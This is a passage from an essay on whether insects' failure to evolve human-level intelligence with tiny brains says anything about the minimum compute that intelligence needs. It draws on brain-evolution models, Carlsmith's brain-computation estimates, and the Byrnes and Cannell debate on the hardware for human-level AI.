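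Parents can make up the difference through large eggs, pregnancy, milk or food. Birds that feed their chicks in the nest have larger brains for their size than birds whose chicks find their own food from hatching, and across 1,176 bird species, those that feed their young for longer tend to have larger brains. *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (Song, Griesser and van Schaik, 2025) extended the comparison to 2,580 vertebrate species. Brain size and newborn size evolved together in birds, in mammals, and in sharks and rays that nourish their embryos, but not in cold-blooded species that abandon their eggs. These are correlations, and the cause could run both ways, since a cleverer parent is better at feeding its young.

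A brain that used no more energy than a bee's would avoid much of the bootstrapping problem, because parents would have to supply little extra energy for it. On this point, the research on parental provisioning supports the evolutionary-cost argument.

Even if its brain uses little energy, an animal that relies on general learning starts out ignorant and still has to survive a period of practice before the learning helps. Until then, it needs either something to feed and protect it or instincts good enough to live on.

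### Models of human brain growth

Learning also has to keep bringing rewards. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, modelled a female who divides her energy among growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain gives her skills, which bring in more energy. She faces four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, against one rival, and with a partner against two rivals. González-Forero and Gardner searched for a mixture of the four that produced a human-sized brain in a human-sized body.

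The best mixture was 60% solitary challenges, 30% cooperative ones and 10% contests between groups, with almost no contests between individuals. Contests could start an arms race in brain size, but winning could then become so hard that growing a brain was no longer worthwhile, and females reproduced early instead. Cooperation made brains smaller, because each partner could rely on the other's skills. In The Scientist's *What Made Human Brains So Big?*, David Geary of the University of Missouri calls the small role for social pressures "surprising and likely premature", and questions whether the model captures how hard it is to live in a group.

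In the model, each gain in skill brings in less extra energy than the last. The result that matters most for insects is that human-sized brains evolved only when this decline was slow. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could slow the decline, because a young person surrounded by skilled people has more worth learning. That is plausible, but the model doesn't simulate culture, and its rate of decline is an assumption.

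The model also can't test whether a small brain could be intelligent, because it makes adult skill proportional to brain mass. In the version with published parameters, half of the brain's 313 megajoules per kilogram per year goes to skills, and each terabyte of skill takes 50 megajoules a year to maintain:

skill = 0.5 × 313 × brain mass in kilograms ÷ 50

A brain of 1.28 kilograms therefore supports about 4 terabytes, and a bee's brain, at roughly a milligram, would support about 3 megabytes. A small brain can hold little skill in this model because the equations say so. (The terabytes are best read as relative amounts. Four of them are over 300 times the essay estimate given earlier for everything a human brain has learned.)

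A sequel, *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), followed the model's population over evolutionary time and found that human-sized brains could evolve as a by-product of selection for fertility. Selection acted directly only on fertility, which the model measures by the number of ripening egg follicles. Brains grew because the inherited changes that enlarged them also tended to raise fertility late in life. But this result follows partly from the model's assumptions, which keep survival constant and make fertility depend on follicles alone. The Konrad Lorenz Institute cautions that confirming the result would require at least a comparison with models in which selection acts on cognition.

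The fit to human evolution is also less impressive than it first looks. According to *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025), three of the model's 26 parameters set the mixture of challenges, and their values are the ones that best reproduce the observed brain and body sizes. The model's Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* also reach their final brain sizes much earlier than in the fossil record. Still, the models make clear that a large brain requires a life long enough for the animal to recover the energy it invested in learning while young and turn it into offspring.

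### An insect that lives for weeks

Few insects have that much time. Learning a skill as hard as the two-step puzzle box would take about a quarter of an average bumblebee's foraging life. Most of what a bee needs to know about flowers also stays the same from year to year, so it can inherit much of its foraging behaviour instead of learning it.

According to the letter in Inference, genetic adaptation may be more efficient for animals in general than a large brain for learning when conditions change little from one generation to the next, or when generations are short. In models by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, very unstable conditions favor learning by trial and error. Learning from others does best when conditions change at an intermediate rate, too fast for genes to keep up but slowly enough that the parents' behavior is still useful. Many insects never meet their parents, so they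 would have to rely on genes or on their own experience.

Bees fit this pattern to some extent. Sayol, Collado and colleagues (2020), in *Feeding specialization and longer generation time are associated with relatively larger brains*, found that species with one generation a year have larger brains for their body size than species with several. *Brain size predicts bees' tolerance to urban environments* compared 89 species and found relatively larger brains in those that live in towns. Large carpenter bees, which are often found in towns, can live for up to two years, while some small forest bees live only a few weeks as adults. But these differences are within the ordinary range of bee brains, so they don't show how much a bee would gain from far greater intelligence.

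An insect's body would also limit how much it gained from intelligence. Van Schaik and colleagues expect perception, thinking and movement to evolve together, because good information is little use to an animal that can't act on it. Insects can handle objects, as the ball-rolling bees show, but much human technology doesn't work at their size. A bee-sized hammer would strike with very little energy, and a fire small enough for an ant to feed would soon go out, so neither would be any use to an insect that could invent it.

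These are good reasons to expect intelligence to benefit an insect less than an ape. But even a small benefit would be enough if the brain used no extra energy. The payoff objection therefore holds only if every insect lineage reached a point, somewhere between a bee's abilities and a person's, where further improvement was no longer worth the time, the risk of learning the wrong lesson and any other side effects.

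### Butterflies, queens and colonies

If short lives keep insects from benefiting more from learning, longer-lived insects should have evolved better learning, and *Heliconius* butterflies did. As adults they eat pollen, which other butterflies don't, and they learn routes between scattered plants and follow them repeatedly. *Evolution of increased longevity and slowed ageing* (Foley, McPherson and colleagues, 2026) compared the longest recorded lifespan of each species, which averaged 177 days for the pollen-feeders and 58 for their close relatives. Eating pollen explains only part of this difference, because even without it, one *Heliconius* species had a median survival of 47 days, compared with under 30 for a relative.

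*Rapid expansion and visual specialisation of learning and memory centres* (Couto, Young and colleagues, 2023) measured the brains of 41 kinds of butterfly from this group. It found that the learning centres of *Heliconius*, relative to the rest of the central brain, were about four times as large as those of most of its relatives. Each side of the brain had about 11,000 of the main type of neuron in these centres in one relative, and 80,000 in one *Heliconius* species. In *Enhanced long-term memory and increased mushroom body plasticity in Heliconius butterflies*, all the species tested learned which colour of feeder held food, but *Heliconius* remembered it better after eight days without seeing the colours.

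This supports the idea that a longer life makes learning more worthwhile, although diet, lifespan and brain changed together and nobody can be sure which caused which. The way these insects' brains changed also supports the evolutionary-cost argument, and the payoff objection doesn't explain it. When the insects needed a better memory, they evolved several times as many neurons. Synapse density didn't consistently differ, and Couto and colleagues describe the change as "replication, rather than innovation" of circuits. If a few mutations could have made the existing neurons store much more, selection should have favored those mutations instead.

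According to Foley and colleagues, the maximum lifespan of adult insects ranges from a few days in mayflies to several decades in the breeding castes of some ants and termites. Long life alone is therefore not enough to produce human-level intelligence. But ant queens are a poor test of whether such intelligence would benefit a long-lived insect. After founding a colony, a typical queen stays in the nest and lays eggs while workers bring her food, so she has little use for learning despite having decades to do it. The workers that deal with the outside world usually live much shorter lives.

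A whole colony is a better test. Workers feed the young, and in honeybees and many ants the colony lasts for years, so new workers could learn from older ones. Most workers have no offspring, but a gene that makes them cleverer can still spread if it helps their colony produce more queens and males. The honeybee's dance presumably evolved this way.

Cooperation may favor smaller brains, as it does in González-Forero and Gardner's model. An insect worker that can rely on thousands of nestmates may not need to solve many problems alone. González-Forero and Gardner point out that, among mole rats, naked mole rats are the most specialized cooperative breeders and have the smallest brains for their body size. According to the letter in Inference, the mole rats with larger brains are solitary species. In bees, however, Sayol and colleagues found no effect of social life on relative brain size.

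Even so, some ant or honeybee colonies would very likely have gained from workers that could invent a better way to find food and teach it to the others. Perhaps a long life, varied problems and much to learn from others have to occur together, and no single insect has had all three. A queen lives long enough, a worker has the problems to solve, and a colony can feed its young while they learn. This explanation is reasonable, but it is hard to test because it could be used to excuse almost any failed prediction.

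Octopuses suggest that fewer of these conditions are necessary, at least for moderate intelligence. According to the letter in Inference, many octopuses and their relatives live perhaps a couple of years, mostly alone, and parents often die before or soon after the eggs hatch. Very little undisputed evidence shows that they learn from one another. Yet many of them hunt flexibly, mimic other animals or use tools, so an animal with a short, solitary life can still benefit from a good deal of learning. But octopuses have large nervous systems, so they don't show that an insect's neurons could support this behavior, and they are nowhere near inventing things across many domains.

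### What a local search can reach

Even if some insects would have gained a lot from greater intelligence, they could have evolved it only through small changes to the brains they already had. Engineers, unlike evolution, can throw away a design and start again, or put up with a version that works badly because they expect the next one to work well.

Development may also limit what evolution can reach, according to the 2024 model. Biologists often picture evolution as a landscape in which height stands for fitness and a population climbs to the nearest peak. In González-Forero's framework, the population can't move in every direction, because development produces only some combinations of traits. The population follows a path across the landscape and stops at the highest point on that path, even if there is higher ground beside it. What evolves therefore depends on where a lineage starts.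 In the scenario that led to human-sized brains, brain size could collapse unless the ancestors already had genes for growing large bodies. The framework assumes that animals reproduce asexually and that mutations are rare and have small effects, so real populations probably have somewhat more freedom.

The evolution of large brains is an example of this dependence on earlier steps. According to the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, a constantly warm body made larger brains possible but presumably evolved for other reasons, such as allowing mammals to be active at night and birds to make longer flights. A lineage without those reasons to evolve a warm body might never evolve a large brain, however useful one would be.

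Genome size is another limit. A honeybee's genome has roughly 250 million letters of DNA, which can hold at most 500 million bits. Naming the target of each of a billion synapses among a million neurons takes 20 bits per synapse, or 20 billion bits, which is 40 times the genome's capacity. Development avoids this by following general rules for how each type of cell grows and connects. A large brain can apply the same rules to huge numbers of neurons and leave the details to learning. A tiny brain in which nearly every neuron had a special job would be harder to specify.

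However, this limit probably matters little for insects. A fruit fly's brain has fewer than 17 neurons of each type on average, so insect genes already specify a brain in fine detail. If intelligence comes mainly from a simple learning rule that many similar neurons follow, a small genome would be enough to encode it.

Evolution seems to come closer to the best possible design when it only has to improve a component than when it has to change the layout. In the human eye, for example, rod cells can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. But the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which creates a blind spot. An octopus's eye has no blind spot because its fibres leave from behind. Vertebrates have kept their arrangement for some 500 million years, presumably because the intermediate stages of rewiring the eye would have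 made vision worse. The absence of a bee-sized brain with human-level intelligence is therefore much less surprising if such a brain requires a new layout than if it requires only better components.

### Is evolution too poor an optimizer to tell us anything?

The respondent who tried to reconstruct Shulman's reasoning about insect-sized brains similarly objected that evolution is a far worse optimizer than people are, so insects show only what evolution did with brains of that size, not what better use of the same resources could do. Anyone drawing conclusions about untried designs would have to argue either that evolution's attempts cover the possibilities densely or that the untried designs resemble the ones it tried. Evolution also had to build with slow, noisy neurons, while engineers do not.

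Supporters of the evolutionary-cost argument can reply that evolution made an enormous number of attempts. A common rough estimate is that 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. Assuming one generation a year for 400 million years, about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> insects have lived. They have occupied almost every habitat on land, and their diets and ways of life differ far more than those of primates. Selection has also produced extreme designs in insects, such as wasps whose brain neurons lose their nuclei, so it may have been able to find a better way of learning.

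Even this many insects could thoroughly test only part of the range of possible genomes. Each of the 250 million letters in a bee's genome could change to any of three others, giving 750 million possible single changes. Over insect history, nearly all of these must have occurred many times in any abundant species. The number of possible sets of four changes, however, is about 10<sup>34</sup>, millions of times the number of insects that have ever lived. Evolution has therefore tested the smallest genetic changes to existing insect brains very thoroughly, but it could reach designs that required more changes only where the intermediate steps were useful, or at least did little harm.

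So the disagreement is about whether a gradual route exists. The best evidence for the evolutionary-cost argument is that animals have repeatedly evolved better learning gradually, and the large gains came with more neurons. This happened in primates, in crows and parrots, and on a small scale in *Heliconius*. Gaining the same abilities without the extra neurons would have been even more advantageous, yet no known lineage has gone far in that direction. The wasps bred for faster learning show that learning can improve somewhat without a larger brain, but only in forming simple associations.

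This is fairly good evidence that, among designs close to existing brains, much more intelligence takes many more neurons, but it is weak evidence about designs far from any existing brain. The poor-optimizer reply is therefore right that insects can't rule out a much more efficient design, but it would be an overstatement to say their history is no evidence at all.

### Why human ancestors are a different case

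The payoff objection is very weak against the version of the argument about shrinking human brains. Human ancestors already lived for decades, fed their children for years, learned from one another and had hands that could make tools. A more efficient brain would have helped them at once, above all in childhood. McElreath (2018) points out in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that prioritizing brain growth keeps human bodies smaller, more vulnerable and less productive for longer.

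But the search was far smaller among human ancestors than among insects. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles date the typical brain size of *Homo heidelbergensis*, nearly 90% of ours, to about 600,000 years ago. At 23 years per generation, that leaves about 26,000 generations. They use 500 generations as a rough time for a new mutation to spread through the whole population. At that rate, only about 52 mutations could spread one after another, though several can spread at the same time. If 100,000 individuals were alive in each generation, about 2.6 billion lived in that period, compared with 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> insects. Chance also removes most useful mutations while they are still rare. A mutation that raises the number of offspring by 1% disappears about 98% of the time, so human ancestors could easily have missed improvements only a single mutation away.

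Changing the size of an existing brain is much easier, because people already differ in brain size and selection can act on those differences without waiting for new mutations. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found that brains in the human lineage grew through increases within species, so size could evidently change gradually. Small brains also remained possible, as *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi* show.

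If our ancestors could have lost a tenth of their neurons without losing any useful ability, selection probably had enough time to remove those neurons, but probably not enough to find a brain built on a different plan.

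## From brain tissue to computation

Among brains designed much like existing ones, greater intelligence seems to require more neurons. To apply this finding to computers, we need to know how much computation neurons and synapses perform and how much of it intelligence requires. Researchers can estimate the total by counting events at synapses, but they have no comparable way to measure the amount intelligence requires, which could be far smaller.

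### Counting operations in the human brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made a detailed estimate after consulting more than 30 experts. Joseph Carlsmith was then working at Open Philanthropy, and Cotra's forecast drew on the result. The central calculation multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes arriving at each synapse per second × FLOPs per arriving spike

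Most estimates give the human brain between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. Many older calculations assumed that each received as many as 100 spikes per second, but Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because the brain's energy supply can't support much more. This gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes arriving at synapses each second.

The lowest reasonable figure for each arriving spike is one FLOP, a single arithmetic step. The spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can imitate this by adding one number to another. The effect actually builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds as ion channels open and close. One published model uses 40 FLOPs to reproduce this, so Carlsmith leaves some margin and takes 100 as a high figure. The total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

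Matching the brain also requires computing when each neuron fires. Simple models of this need about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes the currents through a neuron's membrane, needs about a million. For 100 billion neurons, the range is again 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects learning to fit within the same range, because many of the changes involved are slow and common learning rules only about double the computation. Overall, Carlsmith thinks 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is needed below 10%.

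The range could be too low. It counts no operations for a synapse between spikes, whereas some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With a thousand steps per second and one FLOP per synapse per step, that would take 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. Single neurons may also be more complicated than the simple models allow. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed an artificial network seven layers deep to reproduce the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Running that network takes about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, so running one for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. A much smaller network was enough when one type of receptor was removed from the detailed model.

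Carlsmith gives this experiment limited weight, partly because predicting a system's behavior can take far more computation than the system could perform for us. For example, forecasters may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though the hurricane couldn't be used to do a supercomputer's calculations.

Even a perfect estimate of this kind would give only an upper bound on the compute that intelligence needs, and the evolutionary-cost argument requires a lower bound. Carlsmith compares the project to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to cross the river but not how few would do. For some tasks, the estimate could still be close to the minimum. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the project, expects that at least some tasks use most of the brain and that the brain performs them with close to the greatest possible efficiency. Carlsmith did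 not investigate this, and such tasks may have little to do with science or invention.

### The same calculation for a honeybee

The table sets the human figures beside those for a honeybee, with its million neurons and perhaps a billion synapses.

| | Human | Honeybee |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10<sup>14</sup>–10<sup>15</sup> | about 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1–1 | 0.1–1 (assumed) |
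| FLOPs per arriving spike | 1–100 | 1–100 |
| FLOP/s for synapses | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>8</sup>–10<sup>11</sup> |
| FLOP/s for firing decisions | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>8</sup>–10<sup>12</sup> |

The bee's firing rate is a guess. Its nerve fibres are short, which should reduce the energy each spike uses, so its neurons may fire more often than ours. At ten spikes per second, the highest estimate for its synapses would be 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, still below the lowest estimate for a person. If we make the same assumptions about both brains, the human brain performs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as the bee's.

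However, this gap does not independently support premise 5, that brain size tracks computation. The method assigns the same number of operations to a spike in either brain, so its result is just the ratio of synapses or neurons we put in. It would miss any difference in how much useful work a human synapse and a bee synapse do.

A high-end graphics card from 2022 performs about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, at least 80 times the highest figure in the table for a bee. Ordinary computers have therefore long been able to perform as many operations per second as an insect's brain, and people can run programs on them that evolution never tried. Insects' failure to evolve human-level intelligence is evidence about what a million neurons can do. Whether it also applies to a chip performing 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s depends on how much more an engineer can get out of each operation than evolution did.

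### Simulating a machine and doing its work

Estimating a computer's power the way we estimate a brain's could give a figure that is far too high. Carlsmith gives the example of the V100, a graphics processor with about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one FLOP for each transistor at each tick, which comes to 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

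Real simulations can be just as wasteful. Programmers once simulated the 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, transistor by transistor. The original chip ran at about a million ticks per second. The simulation ran at only a thousand, on a computer that ran at about a billion. Carlsmith counts this as a millionfold overhead.

The overhead is much smaller if the copy doesn't have to be exact. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes attempts to imitate the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that reproduced the console perfectly struggled to run the games at full speed on a PC with a clock 1,000 times as fast. But in the 1990s people played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using programs that got some details wrong.

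Estimates for the human retina differ in a similar way. Moravec's figure of a billion calculations per second covers detecting edges and motion. Carlsmith scaled up two recent artificial networks that predict the spikes of individual retinal cells, and got 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for the whole retina. The retina also does things Moravec didn't allow for, such as anticipating where a moving object will be, but Carlsmith would be surprised if they accounted for a difference of 10,000 to 100,000 times. Some of the difference probably arises because the networks have to predict exact spikes, which a robot doesn't need to do in order to see.

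Nobody knows how large the overhead is for a whole brain. A synapse might do as little as a transistor or as much as a small circuit, and a model that treats it too simply could leave out something essential. But there is some direct evidence of waste. Neurons are noisy, and a brain can reduce the noise by using many of them to represent the same quantity. Averaging 100 independent noisy signals is ten times as precise as using one, but a digital chip can store the quantity as a single reliable number. One analysis that Carlsmith cites suggests that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. The true number may be higher, because researchers usually record from animals doing very simple tasks.

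We would save much less by leaving out whole regions of the brain. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but accounts for only about 10% of its mass and less than 10% of its energy use. A few people born without a cerebellum reportedly have nearly normal intelligence, though others without one have severe impairments. Byrnes thinks that dropping functions an AI doesn't need, such as the sense of smell, would save perhaps a factor of two.

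If the overhead is large enough, a chip could be as intelligent as a person while performing no more operations per second than an insect's brain, even though no insect could be. Suppose that a well-designed program needed only a hundred-thousandth of the operations that Carlsmith's method counts. A human-level program might then run on 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, which is within the range for a bee's brain, instead of 10<sup>15</sup>. A program with the bee's abilities would also need only a hundred-thousandth of the bee's count, so the bee would be as far behind us as before.

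The gap between bees and people might also be smaller than the synapse counts suggest. A small insect brain has few neurons of each type, so it has little room for duplicates that average out noise. If large brains use a greater share of their neurons this way, the human brain's effective advantage over a bee's is less than 100,000-fold.

### Limits that engineers can avoid

Carlsmith lists several constraints on evolution that apply much less to engineers. Brains have to be small, use little energy, and grow and repair themselves. A limited genome has to encode them, their parts are slow and unreliable, and evolution can't start again with a new design. Anders Sandberg (2016), whom Carlsmith quotes, adds that organisms have to build themselves from the inside, using whatever their cells can make. A factory can assemble a processor with tools much larger than the processor and switch it on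 when it is finished.

Limits on volume and energy can't explain why intelligent animals have so many neurons, because they would favor brains with fewer. If anything, they strengthen the evolutionary-cost argument. The other constraints weaken it, because they could force a brain to use more tissue than its task would otherwise need.

Genome size is the clearest case. By the method used earlier for the bee, listing the targets of the human brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 600,000 times as much information as the human genome's 3 billion letters can hold. For the bee, the figure was about 40 times. Human genes therefore can't specify a finished adult mind, and every child has to learn most of what it will know. A company, however, can train a network once and then copy it as often as it likes.

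The slowness of neurons affects how much tissue a brain needs more than how much computation it must do. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a chip's circuits switch about a billion times a second. One fast circuit can do the work of many slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, so a machine may need far fewer parts than a brain. It still has to perform the same number of operations, unless its speed lets it use a method that needs fewer, such as a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before. A brain would take too long to run such a calculation, so evolution could not have used it for anything urgent.

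### What else a large network provides

A large network may be useful because it learns quickly, even if a smaller one could do the same work after enough practice. A child learns to speak from far fewer words than companies use to train a language model. In a 2024 update to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes suggests that size would help because a learner may have to keep track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case the evidence for one of them builds up. Nearly all will turn out to be wrong, but the learner can't know in advance which ones to drop. This would also explain why engineers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

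According to Byrnes, Carl Shulman has made a similar argument. By the rules AI developers use to match a network's size to its training data, a network as large as the human brain should ideally learn for millions of years, far longer than anyone lives. An animal that can't live longer can still benefit from a larger brain if that brain lets it learn more from each experience. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts it is the main explanation, partly because the brain may learn by different rules.

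If the argument is even partly right, a machine could use more compute in training and need less to run. A network much smaller than a human brain might reach the same abilities after learning from thousands of lifetimes of data. Brains and current AI systems divide their computation between learning and use very differently. Byrnes notes that a 20-year-old engineer's brain has done only about 20 times as much computation as it will do in the next year of work. One estimate for AI, extrapolated from language models, is that training a system takes several hundred million times as much compute as using it.

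Insects have only weeks to learn, so their failure to become intelligent is weak evidence about what a network of the same size could do if engineers trained it for far longer. But there is a limit to how much longer training can reduce the size a network needs, because a compressed network that knew a great deal but could no longer learn from a few examples would not have human-level intelligence.

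The brain is large partly because it has to keep separate copies of the same circuit. The primary visual cortex consists of hundreds of thousands of small patches that each process a tiny part of the view. As Byrnes explains, each patch probably has to learn to detect edges for itself, whereas a program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere. Sharing the detector saves memory and training data but almost no running compute, because the program still has to apply it to every part of the image.

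Some brain tissue may serve to compensate for slow signals. At 10 metres per second, a spike takes 10 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres across a human brain, but a tenth of a millisecond to travel a millimetre across a bee's. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum is a workaround for such delays. A circuit could compensate for a delay by learning to predict a signal and sending it early. Most of our neurons are in the cerebellum, so if Byrnes is right, most of them do a job that a small brain or a fast chip would hardly need. That would also fit the elephant, which has an enormous cerebellum and very long nerves.

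### What the brain's energy use can show

Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. An ordinary computer erases bits constantly, so its power supply limits how many operations it can perform per second. Carlsmith reports that Sandberg divided the brain's 20 watts by this minimum and got at most 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> irreversible operations per second. Sandberg's value for the minimum is a little under half the standard value of about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules at body temperature. Using the standard value gives a maximum closer to 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second.

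This ceiling is at least 70,000 times Carlsmith's highest figure for the brain, so it doesn't help much in estimating how much computation intelligence needs. The brain also uses much of its energy for maintenance and communication rather than computation.

The same calculation for a bee shows that physics does not rule out a small intelligent brain. If a bee's brain runs on a quarter of a milliwatt, Landauer's limit would allow it about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> irreversible operations per second. Each FLOP takes many such operations, but even at a thousand per FLOP, the bee would have enough energy for 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range for a person. No known device computes nearly that efficiently, and neither do neurons. Insects are limited by what evolution could build out of cells rather than by the minimum energy that computation requires.

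Engineers don't have to match the brain's efficiency. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has compared brains to birds, which fly efficiently and repair themselves. Planes matched neither ability, but their engines gave them enough power to make up for a crude design. Electricity is cheap enough for AI developers to make up for inefficiency in a similar way. According to a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a machine that used a thousand times as much power as the brain would need only about $2 of electricity an hour.

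Kokotajlo's comparison is a good answer to people who think AI must be far off because the brain is so efficient, but it doesn't answer the evolutionary-cost argument, which concerns the least computation intelligence needs. A crude AI may need more computation than a brain, just as a crude plane needs a more powerful engine than a refined one.

### One graphics card or a thousand

Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI, start from similar facts about the brain but disagree about the hardware a human-level AI would need. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, published in 2023, Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card will be enough. The AI must work at human speed and be as good at inventing new science as the mathematician John von Neumann, but Byrnes allows about three years for improving the program after people learn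 how to build such an AI.

Byrnes starts with Carlsmith's method and chooses low values of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and one FLOP per spike. This gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, and the card can do about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup>. Byrnes then divides the estimate by perhaps 100, because a program could use the brain's learning methods directly without simulating neurons. Byrnes admits to giving no justification for that number, but the conclusion depends on it only slightly, since the card would be roughly fast enough without it.

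Memory is a bigger problem. The essay first estimated that the human brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, or one bit per thousand synapses. The 2024 update raises this limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader pointed to people with exceptional memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. The new limit is about one bit per hundred synapses, which would let a bee store up to ten million bits instead of one million.

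Byrnes left the 75% unchanged, but the correction seems to matter more than that suggests. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could hold 10 gigabytes and read all of it 100 times a second. It could not hold 100 gigabytes, and a card with more memory but the same reading speed could read that much only ten times a second. Byrnes argues that a mind doesn't need to read everything for every thought. People often fail to notice that a painting resembles an old drawing until a friend reminds them, which suggests that most memories are inactive at any moment.

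Cannell argued in 2022 that the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency for a machine of its kind, and that memory is the main difficulty in matching it. In a passage Byrnes quotes, Cannell notes that a graphics processor of the time could perform up to 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second but fetch only about 10<sup>12</sup> bytes from its memory. Unless a program uses each byte about a thousand times, the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. A brain avoids this because each synapse stores its strength where it is used.

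If an AI needs a network as large as the brain's, these limits are severe. At one byte each, 100 trillion synapses would fill 100,000 gigabytes, over 4,000 times the memory of the gaming card. Cannell estimates that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 graphics processors, because of memory rather than computing speed. The same processors could then run about 1,000 copies of the AI at once, so each copy would use roughly one processor's worth of computation. Byrnes and Cannell therefore disagree much less about how many FLOP/s a mind needs than about the smallest machine that could run one.

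Byrnes's low memory figure assumes that an AI can store what a person knows far more compactly than the brain does. Commenting on a draft of the essay, Cannell objected that a program needs extra operations to use compressed information. Byrnes replied that this doesn't seem to be true of language models. He roughly estimated that GPT-3, a model from 2020, uses a tenth of the operations to do about as much useful work as the brain's language areas do in a third of a second. A commenter answered that GPT-3 had needed perhaps 100 times as much text to learn from as a person does, so the brain may be using its larger network to make up for having less data.

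Cannell is right that FLOP/s alone can't show whether a machine is powerful enough. But the figure of 100,000 gigabytes comes from counting synapses, so using it assumes that intelligence needs a network as large as the brain's. The evolutionary-cost argument is supposed to settle whether it does.

Even by Byrnes's estimates, an insect has far too little memory. With the extra factor of 100, the computation Byrnes expects to be enough falls to 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, which overlaps with the highest figures for a bee. But 10 gigabytes is 80 times what a bee could store if each of its billion synapses held a full bit, and 8,000 times what it could store at one bit per hundred synapses.

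### Human-level AI on an old computer

Yudkowsky has suggested that much less would be enough. In a conversation quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he said that a superintelligence could probably get human-level thought at human speed out of a 286, a computer chip from 1982. He thought human programmers might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995, though getting close could take them a hundred or a thousand years. A 286 performed at most a few million simple instructions per second, far below even the lowest figure for a bee. A typical home computer of 1995 performed around a hundred million, about equal to the lowest figure for a bee.

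Byrnes knows of no written justification for these claims. One critic objected that processing live video takes at least a few operations per pixel in every frame, which is too much for a 286 processor. This is a problem for a robot that needs to see, but intelligence may not require vision, since blind people are as intelligent as sighted people.

The memory objection is stronger. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, and Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for a program to match human abilities with so little stored knowledge. A program can sometimes save memory by recomputing a fact each time it needs it, but a 286 is probably too slow for that. Nor can a program compute facts that depend on observation, such as what a word means or which plants are poisonous. It could look them up on a disk, as people do in books, but it would still need enough knowledge in memory to interpret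 what it found.

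## What AI systems show about the compute intelligence needs

Engineers can build networks of any size, including that of an insect's brain, and their networks don't have to survive and breed. Their results are evidence about compute that doesn't depend on how well evolution searches. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes a 2018 interview in which Paul Christiano said that playing chess much better than a person takes "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain", although people once thought that chess drew on the whole of human intelligence. He added that science clearly makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He said a system no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, might conceivably outdo people at it.

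### Chess on an insect's compute

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered chess in 2017, used networks with 27.6 million parameters, according to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). Parameters are the numbers a network learns, and people often compare them with synapses. A fruit fly has 130 million synapses and a bee about a billion. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network for the open-source program Leela Chess Zero. That is more than the number of synapses in a fly but about a fifth of the number in a bee.

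Monroe and colleagues count 7.6 billion operations in one pass through this network. Judging by their figures for other networks, they seem to treat a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, so about 15 billion is the fairer number to compare with the FLOP/s figures for brains.

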